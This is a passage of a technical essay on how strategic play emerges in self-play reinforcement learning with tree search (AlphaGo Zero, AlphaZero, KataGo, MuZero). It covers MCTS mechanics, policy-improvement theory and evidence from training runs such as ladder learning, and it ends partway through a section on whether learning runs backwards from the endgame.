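# How strategic ability arises in systems that combine reinforcement learning with tree search

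## The systems, the vocabulary and three meanings of emergence

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and several related programs learn board games such as Go and chess by playing against themselves. They combine two older techniques, tree search and reinforcement learning. Tree search works out what could happen after each candidate move. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour according to the rewards it receives, and in a board game the only reward is usually the final result. These programs begin with random moves and end up stronger than the best human players, having learned openings, sacrifices and long-range plans that no programmer wrote down. People often say that such abilities "emerge". The word can mean at least three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

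### The game tree

In chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), the players can see everything and nothing depends on chance, so every position has a correct result under perfect play. One could find it by drawing a game tree, with the current position as the root and each legal move as a branch to a new position, until every game has ended. Working back from the finished games, and assuming that each side always picks its best move, gives the true result of every position in the tree. This is easy for noughts and crosses, but the trees for chess and Go are too large for any computer to search in full. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves if each player's turn counts as one, which makes roughly 10^123 lines of play. Go, with about 250 legal moves and 150 turns, has roughly 10^360.

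A program therefore has to leave out almost all of the tree. It can stop after some number of moves and estimate who is winning, and it can skip moves that look poor. For decades, chess programmers supplied the knowledge for both shortcuts themselves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how this worked in Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish scored a position by adding up terms for piece values, pawn structure, king safety, trapped pieces and other features, with weights that its developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. People had built much of what a chess player would call strategic knowledge into that formula.

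### Network, search and self-play

AlphaZero and its relatives replace the handwritten formula with a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers. Given a position, the network produces a policy, which assigns each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the final result from -1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A program can play the move with the highest probability without searching, which is called playing with the raw network. The full program treats the policy as a first guess, called the prior, and checks it by searching.

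The search method is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree. At each step it takes either a move that has scored well in earlier simulations or one that has a high prior and few tries so far, and a formula sets the balance between the two. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it. The program then adds the position to the tree and includes its value in the running average of every move along the path. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that AlphaGo Zero's training in 2017 used 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. When the simulations run out, the program compares the moves' visit counts, which are the number of simulations that went through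 each move. In serious play it picks the move with the highest count. Some Go programs also call simulations "visits".

Such a search is very selective. AlphaZero looked at about 80,000 chess positions a second while Stockfish looked at 70 million.

Self-play supplies the training data. The network's numbers start out random, so its first policy and value are worthless. The program plays both sides of a game and runs a search before every move. It stores each position along with the move probabilities that the search produced (the search target) and the eventual winner. Training then adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the search target and its value closer to the actual result. The adjusted network guides the searches in the next round of games, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero's first run went through 4.9 million games in three days. The developers also mixed random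 noise into the prior at the root of each search, so that the program would sometimes try moves it would otherwise ignore. From time to time they saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, which later researchers can use to investigate when a given skill appeared.

### The family of programs

- Samuel's checkers program (1950s) was an early machine that improved at a board game by learning. *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon*, a 1995 article, puts it beside Claude Shannon's proposal for a chess program at the start of the tradition.
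- TD-Gammon (early 1990s) learned backgammon by self-play from random weights. Tesauro, in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, reported strong intermediate play from a bare description of the board, and play close to the world's best after the addition of handmade features.
- AlphaGo (2016), from the company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1. It had the rules and learned first from human expert games, then from self-play. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, gave it separate networks for policy and value.
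- AlphaGo Zero (2017) had the rules but no human games. After three days of training it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.
- AlphaZero (2017) applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go, with a separately trained network for each. It had the rules and no human games.
- Leela Chess Zero (2018) is an open-source chess program in AlphaZero's mould, for which volunteers generate the games on their own computers. It began with the rules and no human games. By late 2024 most of its networks were learning from stored data that earlier self-play runs had produced.
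- KataGo (2019) is an open-source Go program that had the rules, no human games, and some extra Go knowledge. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, about a fiftieth of the computation that a comparable program from Facebook had needed.
- MuZero (2019) had no human games and no rules inside its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, had it learn its own model of what each move leads to, and it still matched AlphaZero's strength.

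The approach is still in use. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes AlphaZero as its framework and KataGo as its closest practical precedent.

AlphaGo Zero had the rules in the sense that its search used them to determine which moves were legal, what position each move led to, and who had won a finished game. Its designers also list other knowledge they built in, including the 19 × 19 grid in which the network received the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, which they used in training. They left out the ban on filling in one's own eyes (the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive), which all earlier Go programs had included. Despite MuZero's reputation for playing without the rules, the environment still supplied the legal moves for the position actually on the board. MuZero lacked that information only for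 the imagined positions further down the tree.

### Strategy, tactics and playing strength

For these programs, strategic ability means being able to choose moves whose benefit appears only many moves later. Tactics are mostly forced sequences that end in a gain a player can count, such as a captured piece.

Go shows the difference. Surrounding and capturing three enemy stones is tactics. A stone that faces the empty centre may not capture or enclose anything, yet it can decide a fight that reaches it forty moves later. Go players call this influence. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's practice games focused on greedy captures, much like a human beginner's, and by 19 hours they showed the basics of influence and territory.

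The border between tactics and strategy is not sharp, and the ladder is an awkward case. In a ladder, one player threatens capture on every move and the other has only one way to run, so the chase may cross the whole board. The capture can come dozens of moves after the first threat, which sounds strategic by the definition above. Players still class ladders as tactics because every reply is forced and one can follow the line to its end. Influence involves no single line, so a player or a network has to judge what a stone will be worth across a great many possible futures.

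Researchers usually report playing strength on the Elo scale, on which a difference in points fixes the expected score between two players. If one player leads by D points,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(-D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, or about three points from every four games. Only differences carry meaning, and they depend on the opponents and the thinking time in the test, so ratings from two separate experiments don't line up. Wu gives this warning about two sets of KataGo ratings in the same paper. Frequent draws add a distortion of their own, and Silver and colleagues note in the AlphaZero paper that they squeeze the scale in high-level chess. For the study of strategy there is a more basic limit. Elo records how often a program wins and is silent on why. A program that stops losing pieces to simple tricks can gain as many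 points as one that has learned to plan.

### Three meanings of emergence

In the weakest sense, an ability emerges if nobody wrote it into the program. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, Plaat (2020) recalls the early fascination of watching machines produce "behavior that appeared not to have been programmed into them". These machines included older chess, checkers and Othello programs, which combined search with a handwritten scoring function. So even a program whose scoring function is written by hand can, through search, find moves that surprise its programmer. AlphaGo Zero is a stronger example because it learned its scoring function.

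An ability can be programmed to a greater or lesser degree. The psychologist Gary Marcus cautioned in 2017 that AlphaGo might contain implicit knowledge of how to build machines for problems like Go. His point is fair for the grid-shaped input and the tuned search settings, though it is hard to see how either could contain a particular opening or a feel for influence. KataGo is a clearer example of partial programming. Its input marks which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder, so its handling of ladders can't be credited to self-play alone.

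A second meaning is abruptness, where an ability stays absent or weak for a long stretch and then appears within a short one as training time, network size or the amount of search increases. Learning that takes only a few hours is not necessarily abrupt in this sense. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, but it was running on 5,000 specialised processors, and its full nine-hour chess run included 44 million games. Whether a change looks abrupt also depends on what is measured and how often, a problem that also arises in the dispute over emergence in language models. One particular skill can appear suddenly while the Elo curve stays smooth, because the rating averages over everything that happens in a game.

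Finally, people sometimes call an ability emergent because it surprised them. This meaning depends on what forecasters expected at the time, so whether an ability counts as emergent can change even if the program does not. Plaat reports that when AlphaGo won, experts in computer games had expected grandmaster-level Go to be at least ten years away. They were wrong about the timing, but it is much harder to check whether anyone was wrong about which skills such a program would have, because few people write down in advance what they think a network will learn.

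AlphaGo Zero's superhuman strength has the first of these properties, because nobody programmed it in, but arguably lacks the other two. Silver and colleagues found that learning "progressed smoothly throughout training", so the strength did not arrive abruptly. A superhuman Go program was also hardly unforeseen by October 2017, because nine months earlier AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and handmade features, had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

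Some details of the same run did surprise AlphaGo Zero's designers. After only 36 hours of training, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It also learned ladders, which are among the first things human beginners are taught, much later than the designers had expected.

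## Theory: why repeated search and learning can produce long-range skill

AlphaGo Zero's search reads only part of a game ahead, yet the trained program plays moves whose benefit appears long after the last position it searched. The usual explanation is that search and learning improve each other. A search finds somewhat better moves than its network would choose alone, and training the network on those moves makes the next search stronger. Nobody has proved that this must work for a full-sized program, and Plaat writes that a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning "is still future work". The explanation currently rests on an informal argument and on theorems about simplified versions of the training loop.

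### Inside one search

For every move a from a position s, the search tree stores four numbers:

- P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the network's policy gives the move.
- N(s,a) is the visit count.
- W(s,a) is the sum of the values from all simulations that went through the move.
- Q(s,a) = W(s,a) / N(s,a) is the average of those values, and it is 0 for an unvisited move.

On its way down the tree, a simulation always takes the move with the highest score:

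Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Σ_b N(s,b) is the total number of visits to all legal moves b from s, and c is a positive constant that the designers tune. Everything after Q(s,a) is an exploration bonus that favors moves with a high prior and few visits. The prior determines most choices early in a search, and the averages determine most of them later. A move's bonus grows while the search visits other moves, so any move with a prior above zero would eventually be tried, though this may take far more simulations than are available.

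When the search reaches a position new to the tree, the program uses the network's policy p to set each move's prior and starts the move's other numbers at zero. The network also estimates the position's value v, but if the game has ended, the rules determine v instead. In the backup, the program adds 1 to N, adds v to W and recalculates Q for every move on the path. It flips the sign of v at each step back, because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

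After the last simulation, the visit counts at the root s₀ become the search target π:

π(a) = N(s₀,a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s₀,b)^(1/τ).

τ is called the temperature. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits, and as τ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the most visited move. Silver and colleagues set τ to 1 for the first 30 moves of each of AlphaGo Zero's practice games, so that the games would vary, and close to 0 after that.

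For example, suppose a position has two legal moves, A with prior 0.7 and B with prior 0.3, and c = 1. From the point of view of the player choosing, every evaluation below A is -0.2 and every evaluation below B is +0.4. Before the first simulation, neither move has been visited, so both scores are 0 and the search picks A because its prior is higher.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move taken | Visits so far (A, B) |
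|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | B | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.61 | B | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | B | 1, 3 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | B | 1, 4 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.53 | A | 2, 4 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.55 | B | 2, 5 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.53 | B | 2, 6 |

In simulation 2, A scores -0.2 + 0.7 × √1 / 2 = 0.15, while B, still unvisited, scores 0 + 0.3 × √1 / 1 = 0.30. By simulation 6, A's bonus has grown enough to outweigh its poor average, so the search visits A again. A finishes with 2 visits and B with 6, which turns a 70/30 prior in favour of A into a 25/75 search target in favour of B.

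If the evaluations are right, a player who follows the prior can expect 0.7 × (-0.2) + 0.3 × 0.4 = -0.02. Following the search target raises that to 0.25 × (-0.2) + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.25. (In a real search the evaluations would not stay constant, because each further simulation through A ends in a new position.)

### From the search to the next network

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from their targets. For one stored position the loss is

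l = (z - v)² - Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The game's result z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and -1 if that player lost. Silver and colleagues added 0 for a draw when they extended the method to chess. The first term is the squared error of the value v. The second is the cross-entropy between the search target π and the network's policy p, and it is smallest when the two are equal. In the example, it is 0.99 while the policy is still 70/30, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network learned a 25/75 policy. In the last term, θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers and ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares. This term discourages extreme settings that fit the training games too closely. Its constant c, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero, is unrelated to the c in the search formula.

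Each training step computes the loss on 2,048 positions, drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games, and adjusts θ slightly to lower it. The network uses the same θ for every position, so training on one position also changes its outputs for similar ones. Without this generalization the loop would fail, because the program searches only a tiny fraction of the positions it might face.

AlphaGo Zero also tested each new checkpoint, which had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network before it could generate training games. A checkpoint only as strong as the current best would pass about 2% of the time, so the test rejected most checkpoints that were no improvement. AlphaZero dropped the test and used the latest network to generate training games.

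### Policy improvement and policy evaluation

Silver and colleagues explain the loop as a form of policy iteration, a method from the 1960s that alternates between estimating how well the current policy does from each position (policy evaluation) and using those values to build a better policy (policy improvement). In AlphaGo Zero, search improves the policy, as it did when it turned 70/30 into 25/75. Self-play evaluates the improved policy. Both sides choose their moves by search, so the final result is a sample of how well the *searching* player does from each position along the way. The network then learns to predict that result, so its value describes a stronger player than the raw network, and the next search uses that value.

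Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, give the standard definition of improvement: the new policy must do at least as well as the old one from every position, and strictly better from at least one. An easier test, sufficient when move values are exact, is whether the new policy's average move value is at least as high as the old policy's at every position. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, say that AlphaZero's search improves the policy because it concentrates visits on the moves with the highest estimated value (Q).

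The proviso about exact values is important because search can make the policy worse when the values are wrong. Suppose B in the example loses by force, so that its true value is -1 rather than the network's estimate of +0.4. The prior is then worth 0.7 × (-0.2) + 0.3 × (-1) = -0.44, while the search target is worth -0.80. The other half of the loop gives some protection. The program now plays B more often, and if the opponent's search finds the refutation, the program loses those games and learns a lower value for B. A longer search might also have found the refutation itself.

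Oren and colleagues prove that planning further than one move ahead does at least as well as one-move look-ahead and at most as well as perfect play. The proof assumes a single decision-maker who plans perfectly within some set of positions and uses the current policy's exact value wherever a line of play leaves that set.

### How the horizon can grow

Suppose a network correctly judges every position up to d moves from the end of the game, and the search looks h moves ahead. From a position d + h moves from the end, the search ends only at positions the network already judges correctly. Working back from their values gives the right value and move for the original position. The next network can learn from these results, which extends its correct judgement to positions d + h moves from the end. After k rounds, it extends to d + kh moves.

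The process can start without any knowledge because the rules score finished games correctly (d = 0). A search five moves deep would then need eight rounds to reach back 40 moves from the end of the game. Even at that distance, each search covers only five moves and uses the value of the position it reaches in place of searching the other 35. A program with a short search can therefore choose a move for its effect far beyond the depth of the search.

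AlphaGo Zero trains its value estimates on game results, whereas the argument above has the network learn from values computed by the search. The difference is small. If the search picks the right moves for both sides from d + h moves before the end, the game ends with the correct result, so z is a correct label for that position. Opening positions also get labels from the very first game, but the result of a game between two nearly random players is weak evidence of who should have won. Labels for earlier positions become accurate as play improves in the positions that follow them, so accuracy spreads backwards from the end of the game.

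The idealisation assumes a lot:

- The search must cover every relevant line to depth h. With about 250 legal moves in Go, there are 62,500 lines only two moves long, some 39 times AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations. The real search goes deeper than two moves only by ignoring nearly everything, and it depends on the prior to keep the right moves in view.
- The network must be right about all the positions d moves out that the search might reach, including ones that no practice game has visited.
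- The network must generalise correctly from the positions it trained on to the rest of those d + h moves out.
- Each Q is an average that includes the search's own bad tries, and it approaches the value of best play only as visits concentrate on the best replies.
- Both sides must play well for z to be right, while the noise and the temperature deliberately add some poor moves.

An error in any of these enters the next round's training data. The argument therefore shows how long-range skill can arise without anyone programming it, but not that it will. It also gives little basis for predicting when a skill will appear. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late but had learned the basics of influence by 19 hours, even though the benefits of both come many moves later, so the delay alone doesn't explain the timing. The argument also gives no reason to expect smooth learning rather than sudden jumps,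 since a skill that needs 40 moves of foresight might be useless until the system's horizon extends that far.

Some practical evidence supports the idea that learning spreads backward from the end of the game. A 2023 method by Björnsson, cited by Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, starts self-play near the end of the game and gradually moves the starting point towards the opening. This sped up training, especially in the early phases.

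The closest formal result comes from Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. In their version the error shrinks everywhere at once, where the informal argument has a region of correct judgement growing backwards. If the values at the bottom of the search tree are wrong by at most ε, then n simulations give the value at the root to within

δε + O(n^(-1/2)),

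where δ is a number below 1 that depends on the depth of the tree. The second term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many simulations halve it. Search thus produces better values than it started with, at the positions where one runs it. Supervised learning then spreads them to all other positions, and the cycle can repeat.

Shah and colleagues also had to replace the best-known earlier proof that this kind of tree search finds the right value. That proof, from 2006, was incomplete because it assumed that the averages inside the tree converge faster than they probably do. Their proof works for a modified exploration bonus, which happens to resemble AlphaGo Zero's more than the 2006 formula does.

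The theorem's conditions, however, are far from those of Go. It covers one decision-maker with discounted rewards, which count for less the later they come. Discounting makes an error deep in the tree matter less at the root. Board games have no discount, so a wrong evaluation at the end of a forced line affects the root value in full. The learner in the theorem is also much simpler than a deep network: it estimates a position's value from the nearest positions already searched. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as ε^(-(m+4)), where ε is the error and m is the number of dimensions needed to describe a position. If each of Go's 361 points is a dimension, halving the error would multiply the samples by 2^365, so the theorem does not explain how deep networks learn Go from a few million games.

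### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently arrived at the same loop as AlphaGo Zero and called it expert iteration. It pairs a slow, strong tree search, the "expert", with a fast, weaker neural network, the "apprentice". Unlike in AlphaGo Zero, the apprentice plays the practice games without searching, and the expert searches the resulting positions afterwards.

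Ordinary imitation learning stops once the apprentice has copied its expert, so the apprentice can't go far beyond its teacher. In expert iteration, each new apprentice guides the search that acts as the teacher, so the teacher improves too. "Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" takes its title from the psychological theory that people have a quick, intuitive mode of thought and a slow, deliberate one. A chess player who studies positions at length gradually comes to see good moves at a glance, and can then spend the study time on harder questions.

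In this framework, the gap between the apprentice and the expert sets the most that a new apprentice can gain in one round, and the accuracy of its imitation determines how much of that it gains. Learning stalls if the search adds nothing to the network's own choice or if the network can't reproduce what the search found. Anthony and colleagues do not prove that any particular game avoids either problem. In their tests on the board game Hex, a search with a trained apprentice won 97% of games against the same search without one.

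The network should be trained on the share of search visits each move received, rather than just on the chosen move. Suppose a search splits its visits 51 to 49 between two moves. Training on the chosen move alone would treat the runner-up as a mistake, while training on the shares teaches the network that the two are about equal. Training on the shares also gives later searches useful priors for moves that the current expert didn't play. In Hex, networks trained on the two targets predicted the expert's move with nearly identical accuracy, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger.

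### What the visit counts approximate

AlphaGo Zero's selection formula came from trial and craft, so it is not obvious that its visit counts should make a good training target. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found that the counts approximate the solution of a well-defined problem. Let q be the list of the search's average values for the moves, P the prior, and y any candidate policy. The problem is to find the y that maximises

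q·y - λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c√N / (|A| + N).

The first term, q·y, is the average value of a move drawn from y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two policies differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. |A| is the number of legal moves and N is the number of simulations. The ideal policy should therefore pick valuable moves without differing too much from the prior, and λ sets the size of the penalty for differing. λ falls roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search relies more on the values it has estimated and less on the network's prior.

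Grill and colleagues prove that each simulation visits a move whose share of the visits is no larger than its share in the ideal policy. The visit raises that move's share, so the visit counts track the ideal policy as the search learns more. If the ideal policy stayed fixed, no move's share would differ from its ideal share by more than (|A| - 1) / (|A| + N), where |A| is the number of legal moves and N is the number of simulations. In practice, the ideal policy changes during the search because the search keeps updating its value estimates, q.

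In the two-move example, the raw counts are close to the ideal even with eight simulations. They give 25% for A and 75% for B, while solving the problem gives 28% and 72%. With 800 simulations and the same values, the ideal would give B about 96%.

This view also gives a short proof of improvement. The prior is one of the candidate policies, and it scores q·P because its penalty is zero. The ideal policy maximizes the score, so it scores at least q·P even after a nonnegative penalty is subtracted. Its average value is therefore at least q·P, which meets the sufficient condition for policy improvement to the extent that the search's values are correct.

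The guarantee applies to the ideal policy, however, and visit counts can approximate that policy poorly when there are few simulations. A search may discover a very good move near the end, with too few simulations left to give it many visits. With eight simulations, each move's share of the visits has to be a multiple of one eighth. A move that gets no visits gets no credit, however good it is. The same paper proposes computing the ideal policy directly and training on that.

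### A guarantee for short searches

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a case in which a short search makes a policy worse even though every evaluation is correct. Three moves have true values 0, 0 and 1, and the prior gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from the prior earns 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two moves with the highest prior probabilities does not try the third, so it earns 0. Without noise at the root, AlphaGo Zero's formula would try exactly those two moves. Adding noise sometimes helps, but it doesn't guarantee improvement either, because it can also worsen a prior that was already perfect.

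Their solution is to choose the candidate moves at random in a particular way:

1. For each move, draw a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and add it to log P(a).
2. Keep the n moves with the highest sums and evaluate each of them.
3. Play the one with the highest g(a) + log P(a) + σ(q(a)), where q(a) is the move's value and σ is any function that increases with it.

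The proof uses a known property of the Gumbel distribution. The move with the highest g(a) + log P(a) has exactly the same probabilities as a move drawn from the prior. That move is always among the n candidates. Adding σ(q(a)) can replace it only with a move of higher value, because a rival with a lower value would fall further behind. So the final choice is at least as good as the draw from the prior for every set of random numbers, and therefore also on average. In the three-move case, the good move is one of the two candidates about 49% of the time. If σ gives enough weight to value, the average reward is about 0.49 with search, compared with 0.2 from the prior.

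The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that such a guarantee is unusual among variants of MCTS, most of which are heuristics. The guarantee requires reliable value estimates and correct backups, according to *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026). For the training target, Danihelka and colleagues fill in the missing values of unvisited moves with the policy's average value. Their proof further assumes that this average is exact, but a real program has only an estimate. Even so, their MuZero variant learned 9 × 9 Go with as few as two simulations a move. They say the original AlphaZero search works well with large numbers of simulations.

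### Unvisited positions and wrong values

All these arguments require improvement across every position, but the loss in self-play is averaged only over positions from recent games. A mistake in a position that never comes up doesn't add to the loss, so training doesn't correct it. AlphaZero starts every game from the opening position and uses the same network for both players, so a whole region of the game can disappear from the data once the network stops favouring moves that lead there. An adversarial opponent may still play into that region. The noise added at the root, which makes up a quarter of the prior there, widens coverage slightly, but the search can still reject the unusual moves that the noise introduces.

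Tsai and colleagues tested whether the choice of starting positions matters. They stored positions where the search's values had disagreed most with the eventual result, and started some practice games from those. On a 9 × 9 Go network that was already strong, 40 more rounds of this training raised its win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%. When the network instead received 40 more rounds of ordinary AlphaZero training from the opening position, it did not improve. Ordinary training had apparently stalled while the network was still making mistakes it could have learned to fix.

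Wrong values are a problem even in positions that the program visits often. A search looks for high values, and the highest of many rough estimates is quite likely to be too high, so the search tends to find positions that the network overestimates. More simulations help only if they look far enough ahead to reach the refutation. One remedy is to give less weight to uncertain values. Oren and colleagues derive an update that shrinks a move's estimated advantage in proportion to its uncertainty, and report better results from it in 9 × 9 Go and chess. The update is optimal only under their simplified model, which assumes that errors are random and unbiased. That assumption fails when a network consistently misjudges some type of position.

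### Cycles

A learner can keep beating its previous version without getting stronger overall. In rock paper scissors, a learner that trains only against its latest version could go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor every time. Game theorists call such a relation, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, non-transitive. An Elo rating based only on games between successive versions would rise forever. To avoid a milder form of this problem, Silver and colleagues anchored AlphaGo Zero's ratings to results against human players, since ratings from self-play alone came out unrealistically high.

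Board games contain cycles too. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In the proof, players use their early moves as a code to identify their strategies while either side can still win. They then win or deliberately lose according to a prearranged table of which strategy beats which. The table can contain any set of results, including a cycle. Even noughts and crosses allows enough signalling to realise any table of 47 strategies.

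Czarnecki and colleagues point out that these strategies are weak, and no sensible player uses them. They hypothesize more broadly that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles beat one another in cycles, and narrows towards the best play. The theorem proves that the long cycles exist, while the narrowing is an empirical claim that they support with an analysis of nine games.

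If the hypothesis is right, a learner has to get through the wide part. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that it can do this by keeping a population of past strategies and requiring each new one to beat them all. Their proof requires the population to be at least as large as the lowest layer of mutually cycling strategies it occupies, which could be huge. AlphaGo Zero doesn't keep such a population. It trains on its most recent 500,000 games, or 20 batches of 25,000, but always plays against its current best self. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that training this way can lead to overfitting.

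Yet AlphaGo Zero's developers saw no oscillation during training. Based on their work on Hex, Anthony and colleagues suggest that tree search prevents it by considering several replies to each move, so that its plans do not depend on what the current opponent happens to do. This explanation holds if the search examines the right replies. But the search takes its priors for the opponent's moves from the same network, and it may never visit a reply to which the network assigns a very low prior. Unlike rock paper scissors, chess and Go also allow perfect play that no opponent can beat over a pair of games with the colours reversed. Cycles must therefore disappear at the highest level of play. No theorem establishes how close to that level a program has to be before cycles stop mattering, and superhuman strength does not prove that a program is close enough.

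## Training records and probes: which skills appear, and in what order

The theory of self-play explains why long-range skill could build up, but it doesn't predict which skills appear or when, so researchers have to look at real training runs. They have studied the games that programs played at different stages of training, and they have searched saved checkpoints for traces of the ideas that human players use.

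### AlphaGo Zero's three days

AlphaGo Zero's first run trained its network for 700,000 steps over three days. Silver and colleagues published practice games from three points in the run. At 3 hours, the program concentrated on capturing stones. By 19 hours, it had learned the basics of keeping its own groups alive and was playing for influence and territory. The game from 70 hours has several battles at once and a complicated ko fight. In a ko, the players could recapture a single stone from each other forever, so the rules forbid taking it straight back, and each player has to make a threat elsewhere first. Fighting a ko well requires weighing one area of the board against threats everywhere else, so it is a fair sign of strategic skill. However, three games are a small sample, and the descriptions come from the program's developers.

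Go players memorise joseki, standard corner sequences that professionals regard as fair to both sides. Silver and colleagues recorded corner play more systematically, noting when each of five professional joseki first occurred in self-play and how often the program played it afterwards. The program's most frequent corner sequence was a weak move at 10 hours of training and the 3-3 invasion at 47 hours. In this invasion, which is also common among professionals, a player enters the corner at the point three lines in from both edges. The program later replaced that version with a new variation of its own.

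Some human corner theory appeared partway through training, although nobody had supplied it, and the program then moved away from it. It is harder to tell whether every such change was an improvement, because both sides in self-play use the same network, and the program can stop playing a sequence without having found a refutation.

A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, a version first trained on human games, by 89 games to 11.

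### What human games would have added

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games, most of them by amateurs. When tested on professional games, this network picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days of training. The human-trained player was also stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

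Predicting human moves and playing well are therefore different skills. Silver and colleagues go further and suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from the human one. The gap of five percentage points is weak evidence for that. The deeper network from the 40-day run, which was much stronger, predicted professionals' moves slightly more often (51.3%) than the three-day network did.

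Silver and colleagues also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but a table in the same paper gives it a higher mean squared error, 0.207 against 0.177 for the self-play network. If the table is right, one likely reason is that they gave the value error only a hundredth of its usual weight when training on human games, to stop the network from memorising results. Some of the human-trained player's weakness may then come from how they trained it rather than from the human moves.

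### Ladders

The ladder, a diagonal chase across the Go board, is the best-documented case of a skill learned in a different order from the one humans follow. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) explains that the fleeing stones die if they run into the edge or enemy stones. They escape if they reach a friendly stone, even one on the far side of the board, and the attacker is left with a long string of badly placed stones.

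AlphaGo Zero learned to read ladders surprisingly late in training, but Silver and colleagues don't report the hour or any measurement. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) measured this skill by collecting 100 ladder positions and testing their program on them throughout training. The program, also called ELF OpenGo, was Facebook's open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go. Its main run took 16 days and about 20 million games on 2,000 graphics processors.

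Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the network, stayed fixed. Each time the developers lowered the rate, ladder play got worse and then recovered. The program still made ladder mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations a move generally reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them.

Ladders are a beginner's tactic, but they are hard for the program to learn because they require looking far ahead. Human Go players follow the line in their heads, and Facebook AI (2019) noted in its description of the program that they commonly look 30 or more moves ahead. A tree search can also follow the line, but only if it keeps choosing the one sensible move for each side, 30 times in a row. Early in training, the prior is spread over hundreds of moves, so a search of 1,600 simulations is unlikely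 to get that far. The network would then have to judge the ladder without following it to the end. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are badly suited to this because they process the board in small neighbouring patches, and that they end up memorising particular ladders.

The network seems to lack a general rule that works from any starting point. Distance alone can't be the obstacle, because a network the size of the smaller AlphaGo Zero has 39 convolutional layers in its main body, and information can travel one point per layer, enough to cross a 19-point board twice.

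ELF OpenGo reached superhuman strength despite playing ladders poorly, a kind of weakness that an Elo rating does not show. An early prototype won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, even though its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly in mid-game. Tian and colleagues attributed these drops to weaknesses such as ladders, which the professionals exploited without keeping the advantage.

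More recent self-trained Go programs have similar blind spots. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that their AlphaZero-like program misjudged rare patterns.

### Does learning run backwards from the end of the game?

According to the informal theory, accurate judgement spreads from finished games towards the opening, so a program should learn endgames first. Tian and colleagues made this prediction and tested it by comparing the network's choices at each stage of training with those of their strong prototype, separately for moves 1–60, 61–120 and 121–180.

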